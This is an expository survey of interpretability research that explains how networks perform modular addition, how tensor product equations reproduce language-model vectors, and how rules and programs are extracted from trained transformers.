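The formula is exact only for an idealised network, because real phases are not perfectly even and 512 neurons cannot be divided equally among 11 frequencies. Networks built from cosines without training show how much this matters. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, wrote down weights of this kind that solve the task. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, varied the number of neurons in such networks, using random phases and *p* = 97. With squaring, accuracy was 62 percent with 32 neurons and 99.97 percent with 128, so the averaging needs many neurons. According to He and colleagues, a network can learn the task with fewer, but a large number makes it much easier to interpret.

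It also needs the full range of frequencies. A single frequency barely separates the right answer, with a cosine of 1, from the closest wrong answer, at 0.96. When He and colleagues built networks of 128 neurons for *p* = 23, the loss was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.029 with four and nearly zero with all 11.

Swaroop's trained networks also give reason to doubt that the weights follow a cosine. These networks used ReLU and had separate weights for the two inputs, and their input weights looked more like square waves, which jump between a high value and a low one, than cosines. The difference is one of degree, because a square wave is a cosine plus weaker waves at three, five and other odd multiples of its frequency. He and colleagues found traces of those multiples in their own ReLU networks.

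Swaroop replaced all the weights of a trained network with ideal waves of the same frequencies and phases. The original network was 99.98 percent accurate. Accuracy was 99.92 percent with square input waves and 99.96 percent with cosines, so the right shape can be determined only by comparing the waves directly with the weights. The same replacement applied to random weights gave an accuracy of about 1 percent, the same as guessing.

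In another experiment, 30 percent of the training answers were wrong. The resulting networks got only 0.4 percent of new sums right, but ideal waves with the frequencies and phases of the networks' weights got 95.8 percent right. These waves fail as a law of the networks, despite adding accurately, because they don't predict what the networks do.

### How training selects the waves

He and colleagues also explain where the pattern comes from. A neuron's random starting weights contain all 11 waves at once. While the weights are small, each wave develops almost independently of the others. With squaring, its magnitudes follow

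rate of change of α ≈ 2*p* · αβ · cos *D*

rate of change of β ≈ *p* · α² · cos *D*

where *D* is twice the input phase minus the output phase. Training also pushes *D* towards zero, which produces the doubled phase. A wave grows fastest if it starts out large and well aligned, and the larger it gets, the faster it grows. One wave soon dwarfs the rest.

He et al. compare this to a lottery in which the starting weights are the tickets. They prove that if all the waves in a neuron start with the same magnitudes, the best-aligned one comes to dominate with high probability. This happens separately in each neuron, so a large group of neurons covers every frequency.

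This explanation assumes that waves are the right variables to track, whereas Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) derived them from the training data in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*. If *x* is fixed, the right answer is always *x* places further round the circle than *y*. Waves are the patterns that such a shift changes only in phase, so early in training the gradient acts on each frequency separately. Someone could therefore work out a law's likely variables before looking at any weights. Wang and colleagues report that the method also predicted the frequency that appears in networks trained on XOR, a different operation.

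In *Alternating Gradient Flows*, Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025) predicted the order in which the waves appear in networks whose inputs represent some frequencies more strongly than others. The strongest frequency appears first, and the loss drops suddenly each time a new one appears.

A theorem by Morwani and colleagues, restated in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), suggests that the pattern is more than an accident of training. It applies to networks that have at least 4(*p* − 1) neurons, each of which squares its summed input, and separate weights for the two inputs. If such a network separates right answers from wrong ones by the widest possible margin, every neuron must consist of cosines at a single frequency, and every frequency must appear in the network. Each neuron's output phase must be the sum of its two input phases, or twice the input phase when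 the inputs share weights. As He and colleagues note, this result relies on a non-standard penalty on the size of the weights. Networks of other designs have learned different algorithms for the same task.

### Memorising first, generalising later

In their main experiment, He and colleagues trained the network on all 529 pairs of numbers. When they instead held back a quarter of the pairs and added weight decay, which steadily pulls every weight towards zero, the network showed grokking, a long delay between fitting the training examples and getting new ones right. Power and colleagues first reported grokking in 2022.

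In the first of three stages, the network memorised the training pairs and got them all right. It also got about 70 percent of the other pairs right, but only those it had trained on in reverse order, and it failed on all the rest. This happened because a neuron adds its weights from *x* and *y*, so it gives the same output for 7 + 20 and 20 + 7. Each neuron already had one dominant wave, along with a lot of noise at other frequencies.

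In the second stage, the main waves kept growing while weight decay removed the others, and the loss on new pairs dropped sharply. By about step 10,000 the training loss was almost zero, so it did little to counteract weight decay. In the last stage, weight decay slowly removed the remaining noise, and accuracy on new pairs rose gradually to 100 percent.

The network makes gradual progress before the sudden improvement. Nanda and colleagues took their transformer at earlier points in training and kept only the five frequencies that the finished network would use. The loss of this reduced version started to fall long before the full network's loss on new pairs did. Swaroop found that when a network had just fitted 99 percent of its training examples, it got none of the new pairs right, but ideal waves with the same frequencies and phases as its weights got 85 percent right.

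Reading the weights can thus reveal an ability before it shows in behaviour. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, notes that researchers usually derive such measures from the finished network and then apply them to earlier stages. Swaroop's method needed only the weights from the stage being examined, but it relied on earlier work to know what to look for. Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump would come.

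Wang and colleagues found that the outcome depends on how strong the weight decay is. In their account, weight decay sets how fast one of a neuron's waves must grow to keep the neuron from shrinking away. They trained networks on data with 10 percent wrong answers. Without weight decay, a network memorised everything, including the errors, and got no new pairs right. With weight decay at 0.0005, the network generalised and ignored the errors, but at 0.001 it failed to learn at all.

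### What made the reading possible

The researchers knew exactly what the network was supposed to compute. They also had a good idea of which transform to try, because waves suit anything that repeats in a cycle. There were only 529 possible inputs, so they could check every one. The network had a single hidden layer and far more neurons than it needed, which let the irregularities average out.

A large language model lacks most of these advantages. Nobody can write down its whole task as a formula or try all its inputs, and most of its weights join two unlabelled units. Kunin and colleagues mention that researchers have found similar waves in language models that do arithmetic, but arithmetic also has a known formula. Even for their small transformer, Nanda and colleagues said that the analysis took significant manual work.

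### Addition as part of a larger task

In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) made the task somewhat harder by training a two-layer transformer on problems such as *c* = 1, *b* = 17, *a* = 42, *b* + 19 = ?, with addition modulo 59. The model has to look up *b* before it can add, so a law describing the model must include attention, which descriptions of individual neurons leave out.

They could state what attention does. In the first layer, each assigned number attends to the variable just before it, so the position of 17 receives a mark for *b*. The equals sign attends to the two terms of the sum and receives the same mark. In the second layer, the equals sign attends to 17, whose mark matches, and copies it. The MLP block then does the addition.

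The block receives nearly the same input whether a problem contains variables or plain numbers. Exoo and colleagues took the addition part out of the model and ran it on all pairs of numbers, and it got 99.94 percent right. In the neuron they show, the input to the activation function closely matches a sum of two cosines. The idealised block in their theoretical analysis has the same false peaks as He and colleagues' network. It gives *x* + *y* a score of 2, and 2*x* and 2*y* a score of 1 each.

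The model was also 99.4 percent accurate on pairs of numbers that training had excluded in every form, and 99.6 percent accurate on problems that put a variable in a position it had never occupied in training. These figures come from a single model studied in detail. Exoo and colleagues left out its biases, normalisation and first MLP block to make it easier to analyse.

The model learned plain addition first, in about 5,000 steps, and then variables. Until about step 14,500, it failed whenever *b* was the second term. Exoo and colleagues traced this error to attention, which did not yet find the value of *b*, although the addition block already worked.

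## Replacing a language model's internal vectors with a symbolic equation

A language model trained on ordinary text has no single known task, unlike Exoo and colleagues' model, but researchers can give it a narrow one and work out what information it has to track. McCoy and colleagues start this way, then look for an equation that reproduces the vectors a network makes from its input, rather than studying the weights themselves.

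### The binding problem

Suppose a network had one vector for each of the words *cats*, *chase* and *dogs*, and represented a sentence by adding up the vectors of its words. "Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would come out the same, because a sum doesn't depend on order. The sum would record which words were present but not who was chasing whom, a failure known as the binding problem.

One solution would be to use a separate vector for every combination of word and role, such as *cats* as subject and *cats* as object. But Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, object that language would need impractically many vectors, and that nothing would connect the two vectors for *cats*.

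In the late 1980s Smolensky proposed tensor product representations, which build structures out of reusable parts. A filler is a piece of content, such as a word or a letter. A role is a position the filler can occupy, such as subject, or first in a list. Every filler has a vector *f* and every role has a vector *r*. Multiplying each number in *f* by each number in *r* binds the two, giving a table of products written *f* ⊗ *r*. The sum of the tables for all the pairs represents the whole structure.

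For example, suppose the letters A and C have the one-number vectors 1 and 3, and the roles "first" and "second" have the vectors [1, 0] and [0, 1]. Then the vector for CA is 3 × [1, 0] + 1 × [0, 1], or [3, 1], and the vector for AC is [1, 3].

A trained network is unlikely to be this tidy. It might instead store the sum and the difference of the two numbers, which is the same as multiplying them by a table with the rows [1, 1] and [1, −1]. CA then becomes [4, 2] and AC becomes [4, −2]. Neither stored number stands for a single letter, so someone reading the units one at a time wouldn't find the letters. They can still be recovered, because half the sum of the stored numbers is the value of the first letter and half their difference is the value of the second. For example, [4, 2] gives back 3 and 1. Zhang and McCoy call this step unbinding, and it works as long as no role's vector is a weighted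 sum of the others.

McCoy and colleagues allow for this kind of mixing in their equation:

*h* ≈ *W*(*f*₁ ⊗ *r*₁ + *f*₂ ⊗ *r*₂ + …) + *b*

Here *h* is the network's vector, *W* is a table of numbers that does the mixing, and *b* is a fixed offset. They compare *W* to the constant that converts metres into feet, which changes the numbers but not the lengths they measure.

The equation makes strong predictions, because each pair contributes the same amount regardless of the other pairs. If the roles are positions counted from the left, the vector for QMZ, minus the vector for QS, plus the vector for VS, must equal the vector for VMZ. Most functions a neural network could compute would break this rule.

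### Fitting the equation to small networks

*RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations* (McCoy, Linzen and colleagues, 2018) introduced the fitting procedure, now called DISCOVER. A researcher first chooses a role scheme, which assigns a role to every filler in an input. Software then runs the network on many inputs and records its vectors. Gradient descent adjusts the filler vectors, the role vectors, *W* and *b* to bring the equation's vectors as close as possible to the recorded ones, while the network stays fixed. To test the equation, the software uses it to calculate vectors for new inputs, substitutes them for the network's own, and runs the rest of the network. The score is the share of inputs for which the whole output is correct.

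In the 2026 work, McCoy and colleagues first applied this to networks that reverse a list of one to six letters. An encoder reads the letters one at a time and produces a vector of 64 numbers. A decoder then uses that vector to write the list backwards. The team trained ten such networks from different random starting weights and tried five role schemes on each.

| Role scheme | Role of M in QMZC | Roles in total | Result |
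|---|---|---|---|
| Position from the left | second | 6 | Poor |
| Position from the right | third from last | 6 | Nearly as good as the best |
| Position from both ends | second and third from last | 21 | At least 99.98 percent correct in every network |
| Neighbouring letters | between Q and Z | 729 | Worse than both ends |
| No positions | present | 1 | Very poor |

The failures matter as much as the success. An equation without positions should fail, since nobody can reverse a list without knowing its order. Counting from the left would be a perfectly sensible way to store a list, but these networks evidently don't store it that way. The neighbour scheme resembles the one Rumelhart and McClelland used for the sounds of verbs. It has 35 times as many roles as the winning scheme and still did worse, so extra constants alone don't explain a good fit. (It does have a handicap, because it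 gives AABAAA and AAABAA exactly the same roles.)

McCoy and colleagues then extended the test to four network designs and three tasks: copying a list, reversing it, and taking letters alternately from its start and end. Labeling each letter with its position from both ends gave an average accuracy above 99 percent in 11 of the 12 combinations and 97.3 percent in the other. When they trained networks to put letters in alphabetical order, where the original order is irrelevant, the scheme without positions worked reasonably well, so the method does not find order in every network.

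This equation does badly on one of the tests for a law, that it should be short. Each filler and each role has 20 numbers, so *W* turns 400 products into 64 numbers, which takes 25,600 constants. The encoder it replaces has only about 15,000 weights. However, people can use the equation to work out the vector for a new list by adding one contribution for each letter, and they can say which letter and position each contribution stands for.

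### Seven language models

A language model has no single vector for a sentence, so McCoy and colleagues had to choose which token's vector to study. Based on earlier research, they guessed that the vector for a full stop would hold information about the sentence before it. To check, they trained a separate transformer to rebuild the sentence from that vector alone. They did this at five layers in each of seven open models, including GPT-2 XL, Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B.

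For sentences like "The spy helped the poet", the rebuilding was perfect in every model and layer. It was also perfect when the vectors came from an equation with roles for subject, verb and object. For lists of three to five nouns, an equation whose roles were positions counted from both ends of the list did about as well as the real vectors. An equation that used the preceding word as the role did much worse, although it had 301 roles instead of 12.

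More surprisingly, for sentences with varied grammar, positions counted from both ends of the sentence worked better than grammatical roles, even when the separate transformer had learned to write out a grammatical analysis instead of the sentence. The vector at the full stop apparently represents the sentence mostly as an ordered string of words.

These experiments show that the information is present in a form the equation can reproduce. Because a new transformer read the vectors, they don't show that the language model itself uses this information. The equation also misses much of what the vectors contain. Zhang and McCoy fitted the same kind of equation to the vectors for full stops in three language models and report only that it explained more than 60 percent of the variation in each. For models built to produce one vector per sentence, it explained more than 90 percent. The unexplained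 variation could be irrelevant to the sentence's wording, but the model may still depend on it for something else.

### Six tasks in one model

McCoy and colleagues therefore examined GPT-OSS-20B's own answers. They gave it arithmetic such as 7 + −6 × 3, syllogisms, short Python snippets to run, and English sentences to make passive, change to the present tense, or turn into questions. They kept the original vectors for the fixed instructions but replaced the vector of every token, at all 25 layers, in the part of the prompt that changed from one problem to the next. GPT-OSS then wrote its answer using the replacements.

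In all six tasks, the best kind of role scheme assumed that each token's vector contains that token and all the earlier ones, in roles that depend on the task. In "The spy helped the poet", for example, the vector for *poet* contains *spy* in a role that means "subject noun, as represented at the object noun". With this scheme, accuracy stayed within 2.36 percentage points of GPT-OSS's normal level, with the largest gap in arithmetic. Schemes in which each token's vector contained only that token did worse, so the vectors combine several pieces of information. Roles based on positions counted from both ends of the sequence did almost as well as the best scheme on the English tasks.

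Here the equation is much smaller than the model. For each task, it has about 14 million constants per layer, or 360 million in total, compared with some 20 billion weights in GPT-OSS. But the equation covers only one kind of prompt, while the model can do many other things.

Another weakness of the scores is that they measure correct answers, not agreement with the model. GPT-OSS gets only 76 percent of the syllogisms right. An equation could reach the same 76 percent while failing on different syllogisms, which would make it a poor guide to the model's mistakes. Swaroop's ideal waves showed how far accuracy and agreement can diverge, since they added accurately in place of networks that could not. The difference hardly matters on tasks where GPT-OSS is nearly always right, but a law meant to predict errors would have to match the errors too.

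### Editing one part of the structure

If a vector really is a sum of pairs, it should be possible to take one pair out and put another in. Soulos, McCoy and colleagues (2019), in *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks*, devised this kind of edit. To turn the spy into an astronaut, the software calculates

new *h* = *h* − *W*(*f*(spy) ⊗ *r*(subject)) + *W*(*f*(astronaut) ⊗ *r*(subject))

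The edit starts from the network's real vector, including whatever the equation fails to capture, and can change every number in that vector. In GPT-OSS, McCoy and colleagues had to make a matching edit at each layer for every token from *spy* onwards, because the vectors for all of those tokens should encode that word.

Across 31 kinds of edit on GPT-OSS, with 100 examples of each, an average of 90.3 percent of edits had exactly the intended effect. In −2 + 3 × −4, for example, changing the 3 to an 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this type worked 97.8 percent of the time. Edits that changed which Python function the code called worked 95 percent of the time.

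Other edits kept the words and changed their roles. Moving an adjective from the object to the subject succeeded in 98 percent of cases, and moving a prepositional phrase in 89.2 percent. Moving a relative clause can also require a verb elsewhere in the answer to switch between singular and plural, and this worked in 95.8 percent. These results are hard to explain if the equation were only a convenient summary of the vectors, because gradient descent fitted it to match the vectors without training it to change the model's answers.

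One possible objection is that these edits just move a word from one numbered place to another, without involving grammar. To test this, McCoy and colleagues compared two edits that both move *popular* from fifth place to eighth:

- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" becomes "The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the popular librarian".
- "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian" becomes "The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the popular librarian".

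For pairs like this one in the present-tense task, each edit always worked on its own kind of sentence and never on the other. If only numbered position mattered, each edit should have worked on both. The separation was weaker in sentences with relative clauses. In the worst case, the wrong edit worked 39 percent of the time in one direction and 61 percent in the other, so numbered position seems to matter too.

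McCoy and colleagues also tried editing only the vector of the word in question, without changing those of later tokens. Changing a filler still worked almost as well, but changing a role worked much less often. A word's identity is therefore mostly in its own vector, while its place in the structure is spread over other tokens' vectors too. This is a problem for any method that describes one vector at a time.

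Zhang and McCoy used the equation to imitate activation patching, a standard test in which researchers copy a vector from the model's run on one sentence into its run on another. They used the equation to calculate the difference between the two vectors instead of running the model a second time. Across all layers and positions of three language models, the resulting effects had a correlation of at least 0.9998 with those of real patching.

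They also built sparse autoencoders from the equation, with one feature for each pair, such as *actor* as subject. These reproduced the models' vectors slightly less accurately than most trained autoencoders did. Their success suggests that an autoencoder's seemingly separate features can share parts. For example, *actor* as subject and *actor* as object would have the same filler, which an ordinary list of features doesn't show.

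### Combinations the equation has not met

The results so far could have a less interesting explanation. The fitted equation might contain unrelated vectors for *cats* as subject and *cats* as object, and simply add up the vectors for the words in each sentence. The simple sentences would require learning only 176 such vectors, two for each of the 80 nouns and one for each of the 16 verbs.

McCoy and colleagues demonstrated this danger by building two untrained encoders. One followed the tensor product equation, while the other used an unrelated random vector for every pair of a letter and a position. DISCOVER fitted both well, so the quality of the fit could not distinguish them. But when they withheld certain pairs from the fitting, for instance by never showing the letter C in third place, the equation handled those pairs correctly for the tensor product encoder and failed completely for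 the other.

They then ran this test on the trained networks and compared the results with a demanding baseline, in which an equation places all the familiar letters correctly and the *n* unfamiliar ones at random. The baseline is right once in *n*! attempts, which is one in six for three letters. When there were several unfamiliar pairs, the fitted equations did clearly better than this in almost every small network, in nearly all the layers of the seven language models, and in five of the six GPT-OSS tasks (the exception was arithmetic).

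The result depends on a penalty that McCoy and colleagues added to the fitting procedure to make the equation use fewer numbers. Without it, an equation with long filler and role vectors can memorise each pair separately. For the full-stop vectors of three language models, the penalty raised accuracy on unfamiliar pairs from zero to between 86 and 90 percent. They chose the penalty's strength on one group of withheld pairs and tested on another, which is a fair procedure. However, the improvement shows that a fit without the penalty, even an accurate one, is weak evidence of reusable parts.

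The withheld pairs were new to the equation but not to the network, which had trained without such gaps. This distinction helps with a puzzle McCoy and colleagues raise, that neural networks are often bad at new combinations. In one earlier experiment, networks trained on *hedgehog* only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training may arrange the vectors neatly only for the combinations it covers. If so, the equation could correctly describe a model on familiar combinations but fail on new ones, where a law would be most useful.

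In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) worked in the opposite direction, from vectors to symbols, and found a similar structure in a small transformer trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Earlier researchers had fitted a separate linear probe to each of the 64 squares. Each probe used weighted sums of activations to score whether its square was empty, held the current player's piece or held the opponent's. Lee and colleagues used squares as roles and these three states as fillers. Their probe was also 99 percent accurate, with 58 percent as many constants as the separate probes.

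Only the differences between the three scores affect the probe's answer, so the linear probes also needed only two sets of weights per square. Most of the saving comes from removing this redundancy and is not evidence of shared structure. Compared with linear probes that use two sets, the new probe saves about 14 percent. The vectors it learned for the squares are stronger evidence, because they formed a pattern that followed the rows and columns of the board, although the training data did not specify which squares were neighbours. Editing a square's state through the new probe also changed the model's predicted moves as the rules require, with almost no errors, but edits based on the linear probes worked just as well.

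### What the equation leaves out

McCoy and colleagues supply the roles themselves. For GPT-OSS, they wrote a program for each task that labels every token, for instance as the adjective of the direct object or as the second element of the list called *y*. The equation converts these labels into vectors, so it depends on an analysis that someone has already done. Someone who did not know how to solve the task could hardly have written the labels. Soulos and colleagues had found a way to learn roles automatically, but McCoy and colleagues chose not to use it because they wanted to find out how networks represent information, rather than which information they represent.

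A successful fit also doesn't show that a role scheme is the right one. A scheme that records positions from both ends includes positions from the left, so an equation with that scheme can match a network that uses only positions from the left. To find out exactly what a network represents, someone would have to remove distinctions from the scheme until the accuracy dropped. McCoy and colleagues did not test this, because they wanted to know whether any equation of this form would work. The results also can't be used to choose between several rival proposals for combining symbols in vectors, because those proposals are special cases of the same equation.

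The equation also doesn't explain how a network computes anything. McCoy and colleagues claim only that GPT-OSS's vectors come out as if something had multiplied fillers by roles, not that the model does so. In the arithmetic task, the equation adds a separate contribution for each number in the problem and has no term that depends on two numbers at once, so nothing in it multiplies 3 by −4. GPT-OSS multiplies these numbers with its own weights, which the equation doesn't describe. A full law of how the model does arithmetic would also need an account of that step, like the one He and colleagues give for modular addition.

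McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that a short conventional program could solve every one of these tasks perfectly. They chose such tasks because the roles are easy to guess. The roles in most ordinary writing are not, and no symbolic program handles that writing nearly as well as a language model does. The GPT-OSS experiments also cover only one model, because they took more than 3,000 hours of computing on high-end graphics processors.

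### Which one approximates the other?

If an equation is right about 90 percent of the time, symbols may be a rough description of a network that has none, or the network may be an imperfect version of a symbolic system. McCoy and colleagues favour the second reading, which is close to Smolensky's 1988 position. On this view, networks approach an exact symbolic system as a limit, perhaps with more training or greater size, but never reach it.

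McCoy and colleagues' main evidence comes from the full stops after complicated sentences. With the real vectors from GPT-OSS's middle layer, the separate transformer rebuilt 71 percent of the sentences exactly. With vectors from the equation, it rebuilt 96 percent, although it had trained only on real vectors. They argue that the transformer had learned to rely on a symbolic structure that the real vectors contain in a noisy form, and that the equation supplies a clean copy.

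That interpretation is reasonable, but there is a simpler one. The equation includes every word of the sentence at full strength, while the real vector may have partly lost some of them. Restoring those words would help anything that reads the vectors, whether or not the model is approaching an ideal symbolic system. The result does show that the readable part of the vector has the form of the equation, but also that, for these sentences, the equation describes a tidier system than GPT-OSS.

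The two readings differ about the part of the vectors that the equation doesn't fit. If that part is only noise, the equation contains everything that matters. McCoy and colleagues think it may instead be what lets networks handle the fuzzy, statistical side of language, which symbolic programs have always handled badly. In that case, the equation would leave out part of what makes language models work so well.

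## Extracting rules and programs, and counting the special cases

McCoy and colleagues' equation gives the vectors that GPT-OSS stores, but not the steps that turn them into an answer. Rules of the form "if these inputs are on, this unit becomes active" can describe such steps. Researchers have extracted these rules from trained networks for more than thirty years, and the usual problem is that there are too many of them.

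### Rule extraction in the 1990s

Andrews, Diederich and Tickle's 1995 *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules from trained artificial neural networks* compared the methods then available. Some derived rules for each unit from its weights, while others ignored the weights and learned rules from the network's inputs and outputs. It assessed the extracted rules by their fidelity and comprehensibility, among other criteria. Comprehensibility depends on the number of rules and the number of conditions in each.

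These two aims conflict. Suppose a unit has 20 inputs, each either on or off, and becomes active when at least 10 of them are on. If each rule has to name the inputs that must be on, the unit needs 184,756 rules, one for every way of choosing 10 inputs from 20. A single rule, "at least 10 of the 20 inputs are on", can replace them all. Some methods in the survey looked for rules of this kind, called M-of-N rules. A trained unit rarely has 20 equal weights, though, so the method has to group similar weights and treat them as equal. The short rule is then wrong for some inputs close to the threshold.

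The number of rules therefore depends partly on the language they are written in. A long list may mean that the network has no general rule, or only that nobody has found the right general term.

### Rules for attention

Researchers later had some success extracting rules from recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and can behave like a machine with a limited number of states. Transformers are harder because attention lets each position draw on all the earlier ones. In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) tried to extract rules from GPT-2 small.

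Each attention layer in this model has 12 heads, which are separate attention calculations with their own weights. Friedman and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find the features that go into each head and the features that come out. For a given output feature, they calculated two numbers from the weights:

attention score = *Qq* · *Kk*

value score = *Vk* · *u*

Here *k* is the direction of a feature at an earlier word, *q* is the direction of a feature at the current word, and *u* is the direction of the output feature. *Q*, *K* and *V* are the head's three tables of weights. The attention score determines how strongly the current word draws on the earlier one. The value score determines whether doing so raises or lowers the output feature.

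If both scores are high, the result is a skip-gram rule, which matches two words with anything in between. One first-layer feature activates at *then* when *If* came earlier, and this one rule explains most of the feature's behaviour.

Absence rules are less obvious. Another feature becomes active at the *com* of a web address, because *com* attends to the earlier "://". When the address contains *twitter*, *com* attends to that even more strongly (an attention score of 0.097, compared with 0.079 for "://"). A head has a fixed amount of attention to distribute, so *twitter* takes some away from "://" and the feature stays inactive. The value score of *twitter* is almost zero (−0.007), so its effect comes almost entirely from this shift in attention. Someone who looked only at texts that activate the feature would see many web addresses and could easily miss that none contained *twitter*.

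Friedman and colleagues also found a few counting rules, where the number of occurrences matters. For example, one feature is more active if *games* has appeared several times.

Each output feature has about 600 million possible pairs of input features. To narrow them down, Friedman and colleagues kept the 100 earlier-word features with the highest value scores and, for each of these, the 100 current-word features with the highest attention scores. They ranked the resulting 10,000 pairs either by multiplying the two scores or by estimating how much each pair affected the output feature on sample texts.

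About 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe most features well. Features in later layers needed more rules, and the rules predicted them less well. When Friedman and colleagues put a distracting word in front of texts that matched a rule for a first-layer feature, the feature's activation fell, and it fell further with each extra copy of the word. Most features had at least one such distractor, like *twitter*, so a list of skip-grams alone is incomplete.

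The test of the rules was fairly easy, as Friedman and colleagues acknowledge. The rules had to distinguish the texts that activated a feature most strongly from random texts that didn't activate it at all, and random texts seldom resemble the ones that do. A harder test would use web addresses that don't activate the web-address feature.

A hundred rules for one feature might be manageable, but the total across all features is not. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and the autoencoder for each head has 2,048 output features. At 100 rules per feature, that makes about 29 million rules. These are easier to read than the weights, but the attention layers have only about 28 million weights.

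The rules could probably be shortened with better vocabulary. One feature has separate rules for *vehicle*, *vehicles* and *truck*, followed by words such as *sober*, *cruise* and *seat*. A person would replace these with one rule about vehicles and driving. This is the M-of-N problem again, except that the general term is now a category of words. The shorter rule would need testing, because it would also cover words outside the original list.

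### A transformer that converts to code

Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, avoided the problem by designing a network whose parts are easy to translate. In their Discrete Transformer, the residual stream is a list of separate numbers. Each part of the network appends a new number to the list instead of changing the existing ones, so features cannot overlap.

Attention can only copy a number from one position to another. Small networks do the calculations, usually with two numbers as input. At the start of training, each part receives a blend of all the numbers in the list. The software gradually narrows this blend until each part receives only its selected numbers.

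The software then converts the model to code in three steps. First, it checks whether each attention head always copies from a fixed distance back, or always copies the largest or smallest recent number. Second, for each small network, it uses symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits the network's inputs and outputs. Finally, it works backwards from the output to assemble these pieces into a Python program.

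One task was to output 1 if exactly one of the last two bits is 1, and 0 otherwise. If *x* is the current bit and *y* the previous one, the extracted program calculates

*v* = 3.57(*x* − 0.41)(*y* − 0.41) − 0.61

output = −0.56*v* + 0.17*x* + 0.17*y*

Multiplying this expression out gives about 0.99*x* + 0.99*y* − 2.00*xy* + 0.01, which rounds to *x* + *y* − 2*xy*. The rounded formula is exactly right for all four combinations of bits. The arbitrary constants that made the law hard to recognize came from how the computation was split up within the network.

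The extracted programs were perfectly accurate on 20 of the 24 tasks with whole-number answers, compared with 21 for MIPS, an earlier method for recurrent networks. Unlike MIPS, the Discrete Transformer can also handle tasks with continuous quantities, such as a falling object's height. Its worst failures were on div_3, with 67 percent accuracy, and a physics task called magnetic, with 2 percent. Zhang and colleagues had left out tasks such as recognising palindromes because their set of operations couldn't express the rule. The success rate therefore applies to problems already known to have a suitable formula.

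A network can learn different programs for the same task. To find the larger of two numbers, the network normally calculated *y* + ReLU(*x* − *y*). When Zhang and colleagues removed the small networks, attention learned to pick out the larger number and copy it. Both programs compute the same function, so we can't tell from the function alone which one a network is running.

The main drawback of this design is that it limits what the network can do. Each head copies from one position and each small network takes two numbers as input, so a calculation that draws on many positions may need more layers as the input gets longer. Zhang and colleagues tested only small models on simple tasks. As with OpenAI's sparse networks, the method doesn't work on an existing language model.

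### Addition by many narrow heuristics

Addition is a good test for existing language models because it has a short, well-known general rule. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for such a rule in four open models, including Llama 3 8B, and concluded that the models did not use one.

They gave the models short problems like "226 − 68 =", in which every number was a single token. They replaced activations with those from other problems and found that a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operation to the last position. The MLP blocks in the second half of the model then produce the answer. About 200 neurons in each of those 16 layers were enough, or 3,200 in total for each operation.

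Many of these neurons responded to a simple numerical pattern. One was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of answers in that range. Others responded to a number's remainder after division, to certain digits, or to two equal numbers. No single neuron determines the answer. For 226 − 68, a neuron for results from 150 to 180 and another for results ending in 8 would leave 158, 168 and 178, and further neurons could raise the score of 158 above the other two. Nikankin and colleagues called this combination a "bag of heuristics".

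Software matched 91 percent of the 3,200 neurons to at least one pattern. It counted a match if the problems that activated a neuron overlapped enough with those that fit the pattern. To test whether the patterns mattered, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one pattern at a time. Accuracy fell by 29 percentage points on average for problems that fit the pattern, and by less for other problems. Switching off the neurons for several of a problem's patterns at once reduced accuracy much more.

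These tests show that the neurons matter for roughly the problems their labels suggest, but not that the labels could replace the neurons. The labels are also poor at predicting errors. Problems that Llama got wrong had more matching neurons, on average, than problems it got right. The neurons gave the correct answer slightly less total support on the problems Llama got wrong, but the labels don't include the strength of that support.

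Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested whether the same neurons do arithmetic when a problem is written as symbols, as Python code, or as a story. For additions and subtractions that Llama 3 8B got right in one form and wrong in another, they copied the activations of the neurons shared by all three forms from the successful run to the failed one. This corrected more than 97 percent of the failures, while copying the same number of random neurons corrected almost none. But the shared neurons are in layers where the answer is already forming, so this may have copied the answer itself. The result is good evidence that the three forms share the last part of the calculation, but weaker evidence about why the original attempt failed.

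The labels were less stable than the neurons. Only 31 percent of the shared neurons had exactly the same set of labels in all three forms, though the figure for addition was 54 percent. The partial overlap was well above chance, but a rule for what a neuron does with "36 + 59" may need revising when the same sum appears in a story.

### Addition by rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied nearly the same models (GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B) and found something much closer to a general method. They first found that the models represent a number *a* from 0 to 99 as a vector close to a weighted combination of *a* itself and the cosine and sine of 2π*a*/*T*, for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100. With only one value of *T*, this would be a helix, in which numbers climb steadily as they go round a circle. Here there are four circles and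 one shared direction of climb.

Two numbers can then be added by adding their angles, as in Nanda and colleagues' small transformer. For 36 + 59, the positions on the circles are:

| Steps in a full turn | 36 | 59 | Sum | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Odd |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | Divisible by 5 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 | Ends in 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 | Last two digits are 95 |

The last circle would be enough if the model could read it perfectly. But neighbouring answers are only 3.6 degrees apart there, compared with 36 degrees on the circle with 10 steps, so the smaller circles help prevent answers that are slightly off.

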